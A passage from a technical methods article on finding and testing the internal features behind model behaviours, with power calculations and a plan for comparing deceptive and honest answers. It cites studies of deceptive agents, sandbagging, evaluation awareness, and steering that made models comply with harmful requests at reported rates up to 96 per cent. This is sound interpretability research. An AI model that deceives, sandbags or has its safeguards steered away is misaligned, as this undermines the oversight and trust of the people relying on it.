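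Removing a feature fails as a check when the feature has a redundant copy. In the earlier example, feature 1 shifts by 0.5 and its noisy copy by 0.475. With 100 held-out prompts per condition, a test on feature 1 alone detects its shift 94 per cent of the time, and a test on the copy does so 92 per cent of the time. Removing feature 1 therefore leaves a difference that is almost as easy to detect, but this does not mean that feature 1 was a poor choice.

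Removing the whole correlated group solves this problem, but it can't show which member is the original. To find out, the researcher can subtract from each unselected feature whatever the selected ones predict about it. The copy's shift disappears if the selection contains feature 1, but if it contains the copy, feature 1 still shifts by 0.16 of the standard deviation it has after the subtraction. Detecting that shift 80 per cent of the time would take about 640 prompts per condition, so a typical experiment can't tell the two features apart.

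The first row is the most encouraging but also the easiest to get by accident, because the two tests have very different power. Suppose that 20 of about 4,000 independent features shift by 0.5 and the selection contains only ten of them. With 100 held-out prompts per condition, a test that compares the means of the ten selected features is almost certain to detect a difference. The same kind of test on the remaining features has a power of only about 40 per cent, because the other ten shifts are spread among thousands of unchanged features. More often than not, it would miss these ten features, which are half of the true location. A fairer removal test refits the kernel on the remaining features with the training prompts, then tests it on the held-out prompts.

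### Intervening on the features

The checks so far concern which features differ. To learn whether the selected features influence behaviour, a researcher has to change them while the model runs. The steering in the study of deceptive agents used class means, not the learned kernel, so it did not test the influence of the features the kernel selected.

Abdullaev and colleagues steer with a kernel in Kernelized Activation Steering, which moves each activation in a direction that increases the witness function, usually in one step of fixed length. Their main test on language models covered six behaviours, including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and survival instinct. A system prompt discouraged each behaviour, and the score was the probability the model gave to the answer that showed the behaviour. They chose the layer, strength and kernel settings on 50 questions and tested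 on 50 others.

| Average score (per cent) | No steering | Difference in means | Gaussian kernel | Best kernel for each behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 21.8 | 80.5 | 82.5 | 83.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 31.7 | 66.3 | 70.5 | 81.3 |

Most of the 15-point gain on Mistral came from choosing among five kernels for each behaviour. On Gemma the gain was small, and CHaRS, a competing method that steers using clusters of activations, scored slightly higher at 84.4. All the methods also reduced general ability. On Gemma, the average score on short versions of standard benchmarks fell from 71.7 to 59.0 with the difference in means and to 56.5 with the best kernels. On Mistral, it fell from 69.7 to 58.8 with the difference in means and to 62.3 with the best kernels.

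Abdullaev and colleagues also steered models into complying with harmful requests. Over 100 prompts, their method succeeded 86 per cent of the time on Gemma, against 76 per cent for a method based on the difference in means. The rates on Qwen2.5 7B were 96 and 91 per cent, a gap that could be chance, and both methods reached 94 per cent on Llama 3.1 8B. When they replaced the kernel with an approximation based on 64 reference points, their rate on Llama dropped to 3 per cent. An intervention may therefore fail because of a technical choice, in which case the failure is not evidence about the location.

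These results show that the witness function can guide an effective intervention. They don't identify features, because the kernels have no separate weight for each feature and the step moves the whole activation vector. An ARD kernel would change that. Its gradient with respect to feature $d$ is

$$\frac{\partial k(x,y)}{\partial x_d}=w_d^2\,(y_d-x_d)\,k(x,y)$$

so a feature with a weight of zero never moves. If steering with a sparse ARD kernel changed the behaviour, that would be evidence that the selected features are enough to influence it. No published study seems to have tried this.

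Such an experiment would need controls. A large change to almost any feature can disrupt a model, as happened with the Japanese emoticon feature in the sandbagging experiment. The researcher should therefore apply steps of the same length to random sets of features, matched in number and variance. With 19 random sets, the selected set must have a larger effect than all of them to reach a p-value of 0.05. Even then, other features might work equally well. If the intervention has no effect, the selected features may still differ between the conditions. They may be by-products of the behaviour, or unselected copies may preserve the same information.

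### Describing the difference in words

A researcher can also look for human-readable differences without using a kernel. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau et al., 2026) compares a model before and after a modification. Both versions answer the same prompts, which are grouped by topic. For each group, a language model reads 20 pairs of answers and writes a short statement of how the versions differ. A second language model then receives the statement and one held-out answer at a time, with no label showing which version wrote the answer, and scores how well the answer fits each version. The statement counts as validated if the scores separate the versions after a correction for the number of statements.

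On a set of 135 prompt groups about personality and values, an average of 108 statements passed for a model retrained on another model's reasoning, and 41 passed for a model with ten edited facts. None passed for a model trained to forget Harry Potter, although each statement in that comparison had 400 held-out judgements, more than in the other two comparisons. The Harry Potter comparison used a real pair of models but was close to comparing a model with itself, and the method reported no false differences. The null result was specific to those prompts, however, because on prompts about named people and groups an average of ten out of 50 statements passed for the Harry Potter model, mainly about vaguer and less accurate answers.

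Pope and colleagues also planted differences by instructing a model to adopt one of 36 personas. For each persona, they looked at statements from the 35 prompt groups about other topics. On average, 34.6 of the 35 statements passed validation, but only 65 per cent of the groups produced one that named the planted persona. That share ranged from 10 per cent for opposition to LGBTQ rights, which the model rarely expressed, to 88 per cent for a desire to influence the world.

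The statements that missed the persona still separated the two versions with an average AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.96 for those that named it. A statement can therefore succeed on held-out data without describing the difference correctly, just as a rejection with a learned kernel doesn't confirm each of the kernel's features. Pope and colleagues warn that validated statements often combine several differences, and that some clauses may not describe the causes accurately.

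Jiang and colleagues compare collections of text using sparse-autoencoder features. They calculate the share of documents in which each feature is active, select up to 200 features whose shares differ most between collections, and have a language model turn these into at most ten hypotheses. A judge model then checks every document for each proposed property.

They tested the first step on two known differences, scoring a feature's description 1 if it matched the true difference and 0.5 if it was related. The top five features averaged 0.80 for answers rewritten in a different tone and 0.75 for film genres. GPT-5, asked directly for the main difference, scored 0.78 and 0.90, so the features were no more accurate overall than a language model. But in comparisons of model outputs, the feature-based method needed two to eight times fewer tokens than pipelines built only on language models.

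The judge checks the hypotheses against the same documents that suggested them, and a gap of more than one percentage point counts as valid. If each model gives 1,000 independent answers and a tenth of them have the property, the standard error of the gap is 1.3 points, so the smallest gaps that count as valid could be noise. Pope and colleagues use held-out prompts, which is safer.

Jiang and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 2,000 coding tasks with a system prompt announcing an evaluation, one announcing deployment, or no system prompt. Compared with no system prompt, the evaluation notice raised the share of answers with a structured, step-by-step analysis by 22 points, and the deployment notice raised the share that broke the problem into steps by 18 points. These similar increases suggest that much of the effect came from adding a notice of any kind. Without the deployment comparison,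 step-by-step answers would have looked like a sign of evaluation awareness.

Neither method can locate a difference inside the network, but both help interpret the features a kernel selects. If a selected feature supposedly tracks deception but the answers differ mainly in length or layout, the researcher knows to control for those next.

### A plan for one comparison

Suppose a researcher wants to know which of 1,000 sparse-autoencoder features at one layer differ when a model is instructed to answer deceptively and does so. The researcher randomly assigns each of 1,000 questions an honest or a deceptive instruction, words the instruction differently every time, and records one answer per question. This gives 500 independent samples per condition.

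| Stage | Questions per condition | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting | 200 | Self-comparisons, planted differences, and 100 fits on disjoint pairs of halves |
| Selection | 100 | Choice of pooling, penalty and threshold, ending with a fixed list of at most 20 features or groups |
| Confirmation | 200 | One test for each entry on the list, then the keep-only and removal tests |

Each fit uses 100 questions per condition. If each fit selected the 20 features with the largest differences in means, a feature with a true shift of 0.5 standard deviations would be selected about 89 per cent of the time. Most such features would therefore pass a stability threshold of 75 per cent.

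The confirmation stage has to correct for 20 tests, which under Bonferroni's rule means a p-value of at most 0.0025 each and at least 399 shuffles. With 200 questions per condition, a shift of 0.5 passes about 98 per cent of the time. Smaller shifts need much more data:

| True shift, in standard deviations | Confirmation questions per condition for 90 per cent power |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 150 |
| 0.3 | 410 |
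| 0.2 | 930 |

These figures apply to roughly normally distributed features, so a feature active in only a few answers will need more data. If planted differences of the size of interest are poorly recovered, the researcher should collect more data before opening the confirmation set.

Interventions need new questions too. To detect a rise in honest answers from 50 to 70 per cent with 80 per cent power, the researcher needs about 90 questions with steering and 90 without. The researcher can reuse the 90 steered questions for all 19 random sets of features, which adds 1,710 model runs.
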